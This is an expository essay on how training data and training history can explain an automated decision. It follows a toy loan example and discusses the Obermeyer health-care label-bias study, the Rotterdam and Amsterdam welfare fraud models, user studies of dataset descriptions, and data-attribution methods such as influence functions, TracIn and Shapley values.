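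The escape is only partial, because it depends on what counts as the same model. Räz distinguishes a model from the function it computes and describes learning as adapting the model's parameters, so one model lasts through the whole run. Buijsman says instead that with different data or settings we could have got a different system. Anyone who identifies a model with its exact parameter values will say that each training step replaces one model with another, and that no single model could have had either score. That seems a strained way to describe a file that a program keeps updating. But two runs with different seeds differ from the first step and share no training history, so asking why one network did not turn out like the other is closer to asking why one person is not another.

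### Why type of job predicts default

Birch remarks that someone could know everything about how a chameleon's sticky tongue develops and still be amazed when the animal hatches and catches an insect. The tongue's development does not explain why it suits the world so well. Similarly, Mira could read a full log of the training run and still ask why type of job should have anything to do with repaying a loan.

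Ray (2022), in *Two Types of Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, distinguishes two kinds of cause that people may have in mind when they want a model to be explainable. The first kind consists of the features the model uses to make its predictions, and the second consists of the causes in the world that make those features predictive. Mira's type of job is a cause of the first kind. If people in her line of work usually lose their income every winter and miss payments in the spring, that is a cause of the second kind, and it does not appear in the lender's table or in the training program.

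*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, warns against assuming that tools for finding the most informative relationships between a model's features and the outcome it predicts also show what to change to get a different outcome. For example, if Mira found a job with a higher score but the same winter gap in her pay, the lender would approve her, but she would be no more likely to repay.

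*Position* (2026) goes further and argues that all of explainable AI is "causality in disguise". It holds that explanations should target reality itself, and that researchers disagree so much about explanations because they have hardly tried to find the causes. This would make Ray's second kind of cause the only one worth finding, which seems too strong. Mira can benefit from knowing what the lender's program did with her data, whether or not the program was right about the world.

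Training history lies between Ray's two kinds of cause. The winter layoffs led some borrowers to default, the lender recorded those defaults as labels, and the labels pulled the score down. When training goes well, it carries facts about the world into the parameters. But the run would have produced 0.50 from the same ten labels whatever had caused them. Suppose that 60 per cent of borrowers with Mira's type of job repay in the long run, and that their outcomes are independent. About 37 per cent of random samples of ten would still include five or fewer who repaid. With such a sample, the lender would refuse everyone with that type of job because of bad luck. The lender's training records would fully explain the score, but Ray's second kind of explanation would be unavailable because the score would have no lasting cause in the world.

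### Refused rather than what?

Most explanations compare what happened with an alternative. In the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues favour, the alternative is a different input. Räz argues that it can just as well be a different model, dataset or way of training, and that by considering only inputs we may exclude exactly what needs explaining. If the lender should have used another model, for example, advice about what Mira should change is irrelevant. He also rejects the common claim that decision subjects have no use for a model's inner workings. Even if they don't want those workings explained for their own sake, they may want an explanation of their result that draws on the model and its training.

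Here are some comparisons for Mira, each of which changes one thing and leaves the rest alone:

| What changes | Her score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| She has a job that scores 0.80 | 0.80 | loan |
| One of the five defaulters repays | 0.60 | loan |
| The lender merges her type of job with the larger one | 0.80 | loan |
| The lender stops the run after two steps | 0.60 | loan |
| The run starts at 0.1 instead of 0.9 | 0.50 | refusal |
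| The lender lowers the cut-off to 0.45 | 0.50 | loan |

Only the top row gives a counterfactual explanation in Wachter's sense. The next four rows are about training, and the one about the starting value is not useful. *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (2021) treats different kinds of explanation as identifying different points where we can intervene in a system. By that standard, Mira can act on the top row, with some effort, but only the lender can act on most of the others.

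A comparison also keeps the answer short enough to use. Räz grants that one could in principle cite a model's whole history, including all its data and every training step, but he denies that this would be an explanation, because nobody could grasp it. A lender has to choose which part of the history to mention, and the comparison determines which part is relevant.

Training, then, explains why Mira's type of job scores 0.50 rather than 0.60. Because the cut-off of 0.55 lies between those two numbers, training, her application and the cut-off together also explain why the lender refused her rather than approving her. If the cut-off had been 0.65, one more repayment among the ten would still have raised her score to 0.60, but the lender would have refused her anyway. Approval would have required two more repayments rather than one. So a lender that cites its training data to a refused applicant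 should be able to say what difference in the data would have moved the score across the cut-off, because showing only that the data affected the score does not explain the refusal.

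## The objective and the make-up of the training data as explanations

The shortest design-level answers the lender could give Mira are "We built the system to predict repayment" and "The system learned from our past borrowers." The lender could give both in a standard letter, without calculating the influence of single records. How much they explain depends on the facts behind them. Organisations have sometimes chosen the objective or the training data badly, in ways that nobody could have seen by studying the finished model.

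### What "built to predict" can refer to

The lender might use "objective" to mean its goal, which is presumably to lend at a profit. It might instead mean repayment, the label that stands in for that goal, or the loss function, the formula for the error that training reduces. Mira's lender uses the average squared error as its loss function.

Any one of these can change while the others stay the same. Suppose the lender keeps its goal and its label but switches to the absolute error, the plain distance between score and label. For Mira's type of job the average is then

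$$\tfrac12(1-s)+\tfrac12 s=\tfrac12$$

for every score between 0 and 1. Nothing pushes the score in either direction, so a run that starts at 0.9 ends at 0.9 and Mira gets her loan. This is an artificial case, since it needs exactly half the borrowers to default. The logarithmic loss, a common choice for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, would bring her score to 0.50 just as the squared error does.

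The label usually deserves more attention. The best-known example of a badly chosen one comes from American health care.

### Cost in place of need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial risk scores to decide whom to offer one. By industry estimates, companies apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. Unusually for outside researchers, they had its inputs, scores and objective, and could link them to patients' medical records.

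The main sample included 43,539 White patients and 6,079 Black patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and detailed costs, but its developers had excluded race.

Among patients at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, anaemia and cholesterol at the same score. To see how this affected the programme, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. If a White patient just above the cut-off was healthier than a Black patient just below it, they swapped the two, continuing until patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps raised the Black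 share of the automatically selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were because of the label it was trained to predict. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest need for care, but the manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict the cost of each patient's care. It predicted cost well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average. Obermeyer and colleagues mention several likely reasons, including transport, work and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients.

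The researchers then tested the label directly. They trained three new models in the same way on two-thirds of their data, changing only what each one predicted, and compared the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile in the remaining third:

| Label | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
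| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models look reasonable by the usual measures of accuracy, but the proportion of Black patients in the top group nearly doubles from the first row to the last. Because only the label changed in training, this is much better evidence that the label was responsible than a comparison of two unrelated products would be.

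Doctors did little to make up for the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. The figure would have been 18.3 per cent if places had gone at random to people with similar scores, and 29.2 per cent if they had gone to those with the worst predicted health.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 of its own patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the same inputs and training process but used a label that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84 per cent to 7,758. At publication they were working together, unpaid, on a better predictor for a future version of the product.

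Other researchers have since used the case to study how to choose a model's label and inputs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of risk factors, as well as the label, affects which patients a model selects. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method for comparing possible labels before training a full model. Its developers tested the method on 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the available data, and report that it can identify the least biased label from samples this small.

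### Why the model alone looked fine

A full mechanism-level explanation of one patient's score would have accurately listed her diagnoses, medications and past costs, and how much each one added. It would have had no term for race, because race was not an input. Checking the predictions against the outcome the model was trained on would not have helped either, since they were about equally accurate for both groups. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would have passed a conventional test of validity for the same reason.

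The score was a percentile of "risk", which could equally refer to illness or to cost. An analyst who saw that past costs counted heavily might have become suspicious, but would still have needed information from outside the model: medical records to show that patients with the same score were not equally ill, and the training label to explain why.

A patient with five chronic illnesses might score at the 90th percentile, too low for the hospital to put her forward automatically. It would help her to know that the score estimates what her care will cost. If she missed appointments last year because she couldn't get time off work, she could see how this might have lowered her score. She still wouldn't know whether a different label would have got her a place, because finding out would require scoring her again with a model trained to predict illness.

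She also couldn't have discovered the racial gap from her own file, however detailed, because the gap is an average difference between thousands of people with the same scores. A White patient who skipped care because he lived two hours from a clinic might have lost a place in the same way, but his case would not count towards the gap.

### Different rules that fit the same records

Even a well-chosen label does not determine what a model learns. Suppose Mira's lender also records where its borrowers live. All ten with her type of job lived by the harbour. The other 30 had another job and lived inland, and 27 of them repaid. The lender could end up with a table that scores people by job or by district. Either table gives 0.50 to the same ten records and 0.90 to the same 30, so both have the same error, and "we built it to predict repayment" is equally true of both. Mira has the same job as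 the first ten but lives inland, so the lender would refuse her if it used the job table and approve her if it used the district table.

To settle which table is better, the lender needs records of past borrowers who, like Mira, have one feature without the other. More records of the same two kinds would not settle it. The lender can find out which rule it actually has by looking at the finished table or trying a few made-up applicants, but not from the objective. Either method gives it a mechanism-level explanation.

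In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) explain that a set of visa decisions influenced by applicants' religion could look identical to one in which religion had no influence. They conclude that a dataset alone can't generally reveal which causes produced it, and that researchers also need experiments and expert knowledge. Their point is about causes in the world rather than the rules inside a model, but in both cases several explanations fit the same records.

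The health-care study is less exposed to this problem than a bare statement of purpose. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with actual spending and found that the two matched at every level of risk. This was evidence that the algorithm predicted cost, at least for patients like those in their sample. A lender that explains a refusal by citing its objective should be able to produce a similar check for applicants like Mira.

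### What "learned from our records" leaves out

If the lender tells Mira that its system learned from past borrowers, she could reasonably ask who they were and how they came to be in the training data. The data includes no one the lender turned away.

The score also depends on who labelled the records. One clerk might record a default after a single missed payment and another after six. If the stricter clerk handled most of the borrowers with Mira's type of job, her score is low partly because of that clerk's labelling. The age of the records matters too. If all five defaults happened in the year a large local employer closed, the score of 0.50 would be fair for that year but possibly not for the present.

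These are separate facts, and a lender could get any of them right and the others wrong. Cases in two Dutch cities show what can happen when the records come from people officials had already chosen to investigate.

### Rotterdam's fraud scores

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by how likely they were to be breaking the rules. In most years, the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers. An investigation could be a check of bank statements or a home visit in which officials reportedly counted toothbrushes, and even small errors could cost people their benefits. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, analysed the system in detail and published the results with WIRED magazine in 2023. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, sets out the methods and findings.

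The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills, neighbourhood and caseworkers' comments, some of which were about physical appearance. It consisted of 500 decision trees, each of which checked up to nine conditions about a person and produced a number. Each later tree corrected some of the errors left by the trees before it. The city gave the journalists the model and its code but declined to share the training data. It then sent them charts of the data in a file that mistakenly included the underlying rows, without names or fraud labels.

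Everyone in the training data had already been investigated. Some had been selected in a random sample, and others because of anonymous tips or themed investigations, which might cover, for example, all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. The city also added the results for people the risk model had flagged, and it retrained the model every year. Past scores therefore affected whose records were used to train the next model, much as Mira's lender keeps learning from the same ten borrowers.

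This kind of selection can create a pattern in the data that does not exist in the population. In an example from Braun and colleagues, tips uncover more fraud than themed investigations and more often concern women. Suppose, using invented numbers, that men and women cheat equally often, and that investigators find fraud in 60 per cent of cases that begin with a tip and 20 per cent of themed ones. If 80 per cent of the women in the data came from tips but only 20 per cent of the men, then 52 per cent of the women's records carry the fraud label and 28 per cent of the men's. A model trained on those records would treat women as nearly twice as risky as men, even though every label was correct.

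The real data had clear signs of distortion. About half the people in it were labelled as fraud cases, compared with about 21 per cent of those the city had investigated at random. Only 52 people were under 27, whereas a representative dataset of that size would have had about 880. Age was still by far the most important input, and younger people got higher scores. With so few young people in the data, the model was much more likely to have picked up an accidental pattern.

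To test the finished model, the journalists compared its scores on two copies of the data that differed in only one characteristic. For instance, everyone was a man in one copy and a woman in the other. This separates the effect of a characteristic from the effects of whatever tends to go with it. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score in the top tenth, and people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely as people with good Dutch. Parents were over-represented by a factor of about 1.7 in the original data, but only by 1.09 when the journalists changed the data so that everyone had one child and left everything else the same. Most of the difference for parents therefore came from their other characteristics.

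These tests show how the model scored people, but without the labels, the journalists couldn't check whether young people or women broke the rules more often, or whether the model made more mistakes about them. The city's own evaluation found the model only 50 per cent more accurate than choosing people at random. The model's code included a script to check whether certain groups were over-represented among the high scores, but the city confirmed that it had never used the script.

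A 25-year-old whom the model flagged could learn from the finished model whether her age made the difference. The city could change her age, leave her other 314 inputs alone, and see whether she dropped out of the top group. If she did, the figure of 52 would show how little evidence lay behind the part of the model that had decided her case. It wouldn't show that the model was wrong about her, or even that its pattern for young people was false. To find out whether the pattern was false, the city would need to investigate a random sample of young recipients and compare the results with their scores.

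In practice she probably would not have got that far. According to a story by Lighthouse Reports and WIRED that the Pulitzer Center republished, Rotterdam paused the system in 2021 after auditors found that citizens couldn't tell whether it had flagged them.

### Amsterdam tries to do better

Amsterdam set out to avoid these problems. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a system to pick out new welfare applications that deserved a closer look. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, describes how the city consulted experts, tested for bias and gave the journalists several versions of the model. An advisory council that included welfare recipients opposed the project. Before it stopped taking part, the council persuaded the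 city to drop age and some other inputs.

The final model's mechanism was much better than Rotterdam's. It used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and number of recorded addresses, none of which was gender, nationality or age. It was also a type of model that people can read fairly easily, because it shows how each input contributes to the score.

The training data, drawn from 3,400 past investigations, had familiar weaknesses. The label was "investigation worthy", which the city admitted was open to interpretation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that more than half the records had this label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in ordinary practice.

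This mattered more in Amsterdam than it would have in Rotterdam. Rotterdam selected the people with the highest scores, so a model that overestimated everyone's risk by the same amount would still have selected the same people. Amsterdam flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. If scores are generally too high, a fixed cut-off flags too many people, and an applicant who scores 0.60 can't take that to mean a 60 per cent chance that something is wrong.

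The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff investigated the flagged ones again, with no consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were mistaken. Whether the model was biased depended on how one counted:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Applicants it flagged wrongly | 13.70% | 17.68% |
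| Wrong flags among people who did not warrant investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrong flags among everyone it flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the top three measures, but on the last it disadvantaged Dutch applicants, because its flags against them were more likely to be wrong. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, no adjustment can generally make all such measures equal. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged.

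The first version of the model probably did not get its bias simply by copying the caseworkers' prejudices. When the city checked the caseworkers, it found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, whereas the model was more likely to wrongly flag men and people without Dutch nationality. Something else about the data or the training must have contributed, so the explanation that it learned from biased records could be true and still mislead readers about which groups the model was biased against.

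The city then changed how much each record counted in training. Among people labelled investigation worthy, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to the others, and it did the opposite among people without that label. Reweighting would also change Mira's result. If her lender counted every repayment in her table one and a half times, her score would be 7.5 out of 12.5, or 0.60, and she would get her loan even though the borrowers had behaved no differently.

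Reweighting removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants in the city's tests, but it widened the gap between parents and non-parents. Between June and August 2023 the city used the new version on real applications, and the whole pilot covered nearly 1,600. This time the model was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000 plus €35,000 on outside advice.

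Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a cut-off that was too low, but found no clear cause for the reversal in bias. The applicants of summer 2023 may have differed from those in the earlier records, but nobody has shown that they did. If they did differ, the age of the data would be part of the explanation.

Suppose a Dutch applicant was flagged during the pilot. She could see from the readable model that her assets and number of addresses had raised her score. She could not see from it that the city had changed the weight of other people's records according to their nationality, because that happened before the model was final. The city could tell her whether the reweighting had affected her result, because it still had the earlier version and could run her application through both. If only the reweighted version flagged her, the reweighting made the difference. Dutch applicants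 as a group fared worse in the pilot, but that would not establish that the reweighting caused her flag, since the original version might have flagged her too.

### How people respond to descriptions of training data

Few people affected by automated decisions have seen a description of the data behind them, so researchers have tested such descriptions on volunteers, using invented or prototype systems. Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, first interviewed 17 people and used their comments to refine a set of questions and answers about a dataset. The questions covered how the data had been collected and labelled, whose data it was, what it was suitable for and what problems it had.

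They then showed four such descriptions to 27 people, ranging from beginners to people with machine-learning experience. The descriptions for a bail system and a system that reads facial expressions contained obvious warning signs, such as small samples and a poor balance of race and gender. Those for university admissions and voice recognition described fairly balanced data. Participants' median trust ratings were 31 for the balanced data and 26.5 for the flawed data, on a scale from 6 to 42. Their median fairness ratings were 22.5 and 17.5, respectively, on a scale from 4 to 28. Both differences were statistically significant, and expertise made no significant difference.

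The result suggests that people use what they read about training data, but the study's design makes this uncertain. The flawed data was always paired with bail and facial expressions, so some of the distrust may have been about those uses. The study also lacked a control group that received no description. In the interviews, five participants said that simply having an explanation increased their trust, which weakens the case that such descriptions will help people spot bad systems.

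Six of the 27 said that the descriptions weren't enough to judge fairness, and three of those, all experts, wanted to know which factors went into the decisions. Others looked for people like themselves in the data. One imagined being an Indian student rejected by a university, and said that if only 1 per cent of the records came from Indians, he would suspect that the model had too little data about people like him. The suspicion is sensible, but the percentage alone can't confirm it, because a model can be accurate for a small group and he might have been rejected whatever the data contained.

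Other experiments suggest that people notice flaws in training data less readily when nobody points them out. In the study behind *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), participants saw examples from the training data of a system for recognising emotions, in which all the happy faces were white and all the unhappy ones Black. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* reports that participants failed to notice the pattern. They judged the system's bias by its performance instead, although Black participants did perceive more bias when all the unhappy faces were Black. The earlier volunteers found the imbalance much easier to spot, perhaps because they had seen percentages and bar charts.

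Reassuring descriptions can also raise trust by themselves. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, tested 430 people with a prototype classification system. Signs of careful labelling made the training data seem more credible, which increased trust in the system unless participants saw it perform in a biased way. In *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), an experiment with 597 people, signs of racial diversity among the people in the data or its labellers raised trust and expectations of fairness. A company could take advantage of this by advertising a diverse dataset. The Amsterdam pilot shows that well-intentioned work on the data does not guarantee a fair result.

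The way training data is described can also affect how people judge a system. Anik and Bunt (2024), in *Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations*, asked 39 people to criticise an automated hiring system and found that the accuracy of their criticisms depended partly on whether its training data was described to them as a story or as questions and answers. In a later study with 32 participants, Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, compared summaries with detailed descriptions. The detailed descriptions took more mental effort, but participants preferred them, felt they understood more, and rated the systems as fairer and more trustworthy.

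People can feel better informed without understanding more, and the researchers found actual understanding hard to measure. In a separate position paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, Anik and Bunt (2026) warn that detailed descriptions may leave people overconfident. They suggest adding a label to explain that the description can help readers assess the data's coverage and limitations, but not verify that any individual prediction is correct or fair. The label would be accurate, but it would be strange to attach it to the lender's answer to Mira, since that answer is supposed to be about her own refusal.

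## How influential training examples are computed

An explanation that names particular records can be specific to Mira's refusal, unlike a description of the whole dataset, which is the same for every applicant. The borrowers who affected her score may have had no effect on anyone else's. To give her such an explanation, the lender has to work out how much each record affected her score.

### Leaving one borrower out

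The simplest test is leave-one-out retraining. The lender deletes one record, trains again in exactly the same way and compares the outputs. For training data $D$, a record $z$ and an application $x$, the effect of deleting the record is

$$f(T(D\setminus z),x)-f(T(D),x),$$

where $T$ again stands for training and $f$ for the finished model's computation.

If one of the five defaulters with Mira's type of job had been missing from the data, it would have included nine borrowers with that type of job, five of whom repaid. Her score would have been 5/9, or about 0.556, just above the cut-off of 0.55, and she would have got her loan. The same is true of the other four defaulters, so no single defaulter is the reason for her refusal. Without one of the repayers, her score would have been 4/9, or about 0.444. Deleting a borrower with a different type of job would not have changed her score.

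Hammoudeh and Lowd trace the idea back to statisticians who wanted to find the outliers in a linear regression. They could have refitted the regression without each data point in turn, but this took a lot of computation, so they looked for shortcuts. Refitting takes far more computation now. Testing every row of Nubank's training data this way would take 203 million training runs.

### Estimating the change without retraining

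*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied one of the statisticians' shortcuts to modern machine learning. The method estimates the effect of deleting a record by calculating what would happen if the record counted very slightly more, then extrapolating to deletion.

Suppose there are $n$ records, and write $L(z,\theta)$ for the error on record $z$ when the parameters are $\theta$. Training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ with the lowest average error. If we give record $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, training finds slightly different parameters $\hat\theta_\epsilon$, which minimise

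$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(z_i,\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta).$$

At a minimum the slope is zero, so

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0.$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the gradient, which gives the slope of a record's error with respect to each parameter. It shows which way the record pulls the parameters, and how hard. Differentiating the equation with respect to $\epsilon$, and then setting $\epsilon$ to zero, gives

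$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}+\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average error. It measures how sharply the error rises as the parameters move away from the minimum, and therefore how strongly the data as a whole resist the pull of one record. Every record starts with a weight of $1/n$, so deleting one means setting $\epsilon=-1/n$:

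$$\hat\theta_{-z}-\hat\theta\approx\frac1n H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The last step is to convert this change in the parameters into a change in an output. Koh and Liang use the error on a new case, but calculating that error requires the true outcome, and nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, give a more general version for any quantity $f$ that depends smoothly on the parameters, so the lender can use Mira's score itself:

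$$f(\hat\theta_{-z})-f(\hat\theta)\approx\frac1n\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Mira's score $s$ is a single parameter, so we can do this by hand. A defaulter has the label 0 and an error of $s^2$, which has a gradient of $2s$, or 1 when $s$ is 0.50. The average error over the ten borrowers has a second derivative of 2. The estimated change is therefore

$$\frac1{10}\times\frac12\times1=\frac{0.50-0}{10}=0.05,$$

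which brings her score to 0.55. The lender approves only scores above 0.55, so the approximation predicts a refusal where retraining gives an approval.

The estimate is slightly too small because the Hessian still includes the deleted borrower. If we remove only a fraction $w$ of one defaulter's weight, the exact score is

$$\frac{5}{10-w}=0.5+0.05w+0.005w^2+\dots$$

The influence function includes only the first-order term, $0.05w$. Adding the next term would give 0.555 for a full deletion, which is enough for the loan. With 1,000 borrowers, half of them defaulters, the error in the first-order estimate would be about 0.0000005 instead of 0.0056. But deleting one defaulter would then change the score by only 0.0005, so it would rarely change a loan decision.

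The Hessian for a network as large as Nubank's, with 330 million parameters, would have about 10<sup>17</sup> entries, too many to write down. Koh and Liang avoid computing it in full by estimating the product of $H^{-1}$ and $\nabla f$ once for each prediction and combining the result with every record's gradient. A later approximation, EK-FAC, treats the network one layer at a time and builds each layer's part of the Hessian from much smaller matrices. The formula also assumes that the error changes smoothly with the parameters, so it does not apply directly to decision trees like Rotterdam's, whereas leave-one-out retraining works for any type of model.

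In Koh and Liang's own small tests, the estimates closely matched the results of retraining for a simple model that recognised handwritten digits. For a neural network with 2,616 parameters, they report a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes, although the network had not finished training. Deng and colleagues cite later work that found the estimates sensitive to the model's size and training settings.

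### Following a record through the training run

Other methods estimate a record's effect during training. TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, estimates how much a record influenced a prediction. At each of several checkpoints, it multiplies the record's gradient by the gradient of the prediction and by the learning rate, then adds up the results.

In the run that lowered Mira's score from 0.9 to 0.50, each defaulter changes the score by $-0.05s$ at every step, where $s$ is the score before the step. The table covers one defaulter, and its last column shows the result of a different method, unrolling.

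| Step | Score before the step | The defaulter's push | Total of its pushes (TracIn) | Effect that remains (unrolling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | −0.045 | −0.045 | −0.045 |
| 2 | 0.70 | −0.035 | −0.080 | −0.058 |
| 3 | 0.60 | −0.030 | −0.110 | −0.059 |
| 4 | 0.55 | −0.028 | −0.138 | −0.057 |
| 20 | 0.50 | −0.025 | −0.540 | −0.050 |

The TracIn total keeps growing even after the score has settled, because each defaulter keeps pushing the score down by 0.025 per step while each repayer pushes it up by the same amount. The totals therefore don't predict what deleting a record would do, and we can't conclude that Mira would have scored 1.04 without this defaulter. TracIn does correctly separate the borrowers who pulled her score down from those who pulled it up, and it requires no retraining.

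Unrolling accounts for how later steps change the effect of earlier ones. Each step in Mira's run closes half the gap, which also halves the remaining effect of a defaulter's earlier pushes. The step then adds the defaulter's new push. The total effect settles at −0.05, so deleting the defaulter would add about 0.05. The influence function gives the same estimate because this run reaches the minimum. Many real runs stop before the minimum, but unrolling still applies to them because it follows the steps the program took.

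For a large network, the calculation runs backwards from the final model and needs the parameters at every training step. Storing them all would take far too much space. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids this with an algorithm called REPLAY. *GUILD* (2026), which applies the method to imitation learning, explains that REPLAY saves only some checkpoints. When it needs the parameters from between two of them, it repeats the training steps from the earlier one. In practice, attributing one prediction takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

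### Retraining on many smaller datasets

A lender that can train many models might use a datamodel instead. The lender trains a model on each of many random selections of the records and notes Mira's score each time. It then fits a simple model, the datamodel, that predicts her score from which records were included. There are 252 ways to choose five of her ten borrowers, and in each case her score is the number of repayers chosen, divided by five. A datamodel that adds 0.2 for every repayer and nothing for a defaulter therefore predicts all 252 scores exactly.

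This datamodel is accurate for sets of five, where replacing a defaulter with a repayer adds 0.2, but in the full set of ten the same change adds only 0.1. A datamodel's estimates therefore depend on how much data each training run includes. However, the lender can use the same collection of trained models to study every applicant's score, which saves some computation.

TRAK, a 2023 method by Sung Min Park and colleagues, needs far fewer models. It approximates each trained network with a linear model whose inputs are the records' gradients, and compresses those gradients by random projection to save space. Deng and colleagues classify it as a variant of the influence function.

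The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou applied it to training data in 2019. If Mira's ten borrowers are added one at a time in random order, each addition can move the score. A borrower's Shapley value is the average movement when that borrower is added, taken over all possible orders. With no borrowers, the score is at its starting value of 0.9. Each defaulter has a value of about −0.197 and each repayer about +0.117. The ten values add up to −0.4, which is the whole fall from 0.9 to 0.50.

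That property makes Shapley values attractive for dividing credit or payment among the people who supplied the data. An exact calculation for ten borrowers requires the score for all 1,024 subsets, and each extra record doubles that number. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) note in *Concept Influence* that Shapley values and leave-one-out retraining now require too much computation even for small models.

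| Method | What it measures | One defaulter's effect on Mira's score | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | the change from deleting the record and retraining | −0.056 | a training run for every record |
| Influence function | the effect of a tiny change in weight, extended to deletion | −0.050 | a gradient for every record and an estimate involving the Hessian |
| TracIn | the total of the record's direct pushes | −0.540 after 20 steps | a gradient for every record at each checkpoint |
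| Unrolling | the effect of a tiny change in weight, followed through the run | −0.050 | several training runs for every prediction |
| Datamodel, sets of five | the average effect in smaller datasets | −0.2 compared with a repayer | many training runs, which serve for all predictions |
| Shapley value | the average effect in datasets of every size | −0.197 | a training run for every subset, or for a sample of them |

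Only the top row directly shows whether Mira would have got her loan if a particular borrower's record had been left out of the training data. If the lender misread the Shapley value as showing this, it would tell her she would have scored 0.697 without one defaulter's record, which is wrong by 0.14. A lender that tells an applicant a record was influential should therefore also say which of these quantities it calculated.

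### Influential records and similar ones

The past borrowers most like Mira may not be the ones who affected her score, so showing her those borrowers, though less work for the lender, may not explain it. Koh and Liang explain why by working out the influence formula for logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. A training record's influence depends partly on how similar it is to the case being scored. But a record also has more influence if the model fits it badly, or if it is unusual in a way that leaves few other records to counteract its effect.

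For example, their model was trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and one of the training images that most hurt its prediction for a certain 7 was itself a 7. For the model, the two 7s were so different that training on the first lowered the probability it gave to the test image being a 7.

Koh and Liang also compared two models that tell dogs from fish, both trained on 900 images of each animal. One was a neural network, and the other compared images more or less pixel by pixel. When the pixel-based model classified a test photo of a fish, training images that looked less like the photo had less influence. For the network, the fifth most helpful training image for that photo was of a dog. Similarity therefore predicts influence better for some models than for others.

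Mira's lender could see the same thing if it merged her type of job with the larger one. Of the 40 borrowers in the merged group, eight defaulted, five with her type of job and three with the other. Deleting any of the eight raises her score from 0.80 to 32/39, or about 0.82. The three with the other type of job are less like Mira than the five are, but all eight have the same influence on her score.

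*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) gives a more extreme example. A model has to learn that an outcome is the sum of two features, but the second feature is zero in every training record except one. When a new case has only the second feature, that one record accounts for the entire prediction, however many other records there are. The paper also traces predictions to regions of training images. When a training photo showed a person and a dog, the person mattered most for a test image of a person, and the dog mattered most for a test image of a dog. A lender could similarly want to know which part of a past borrower's record affected Mira's score.

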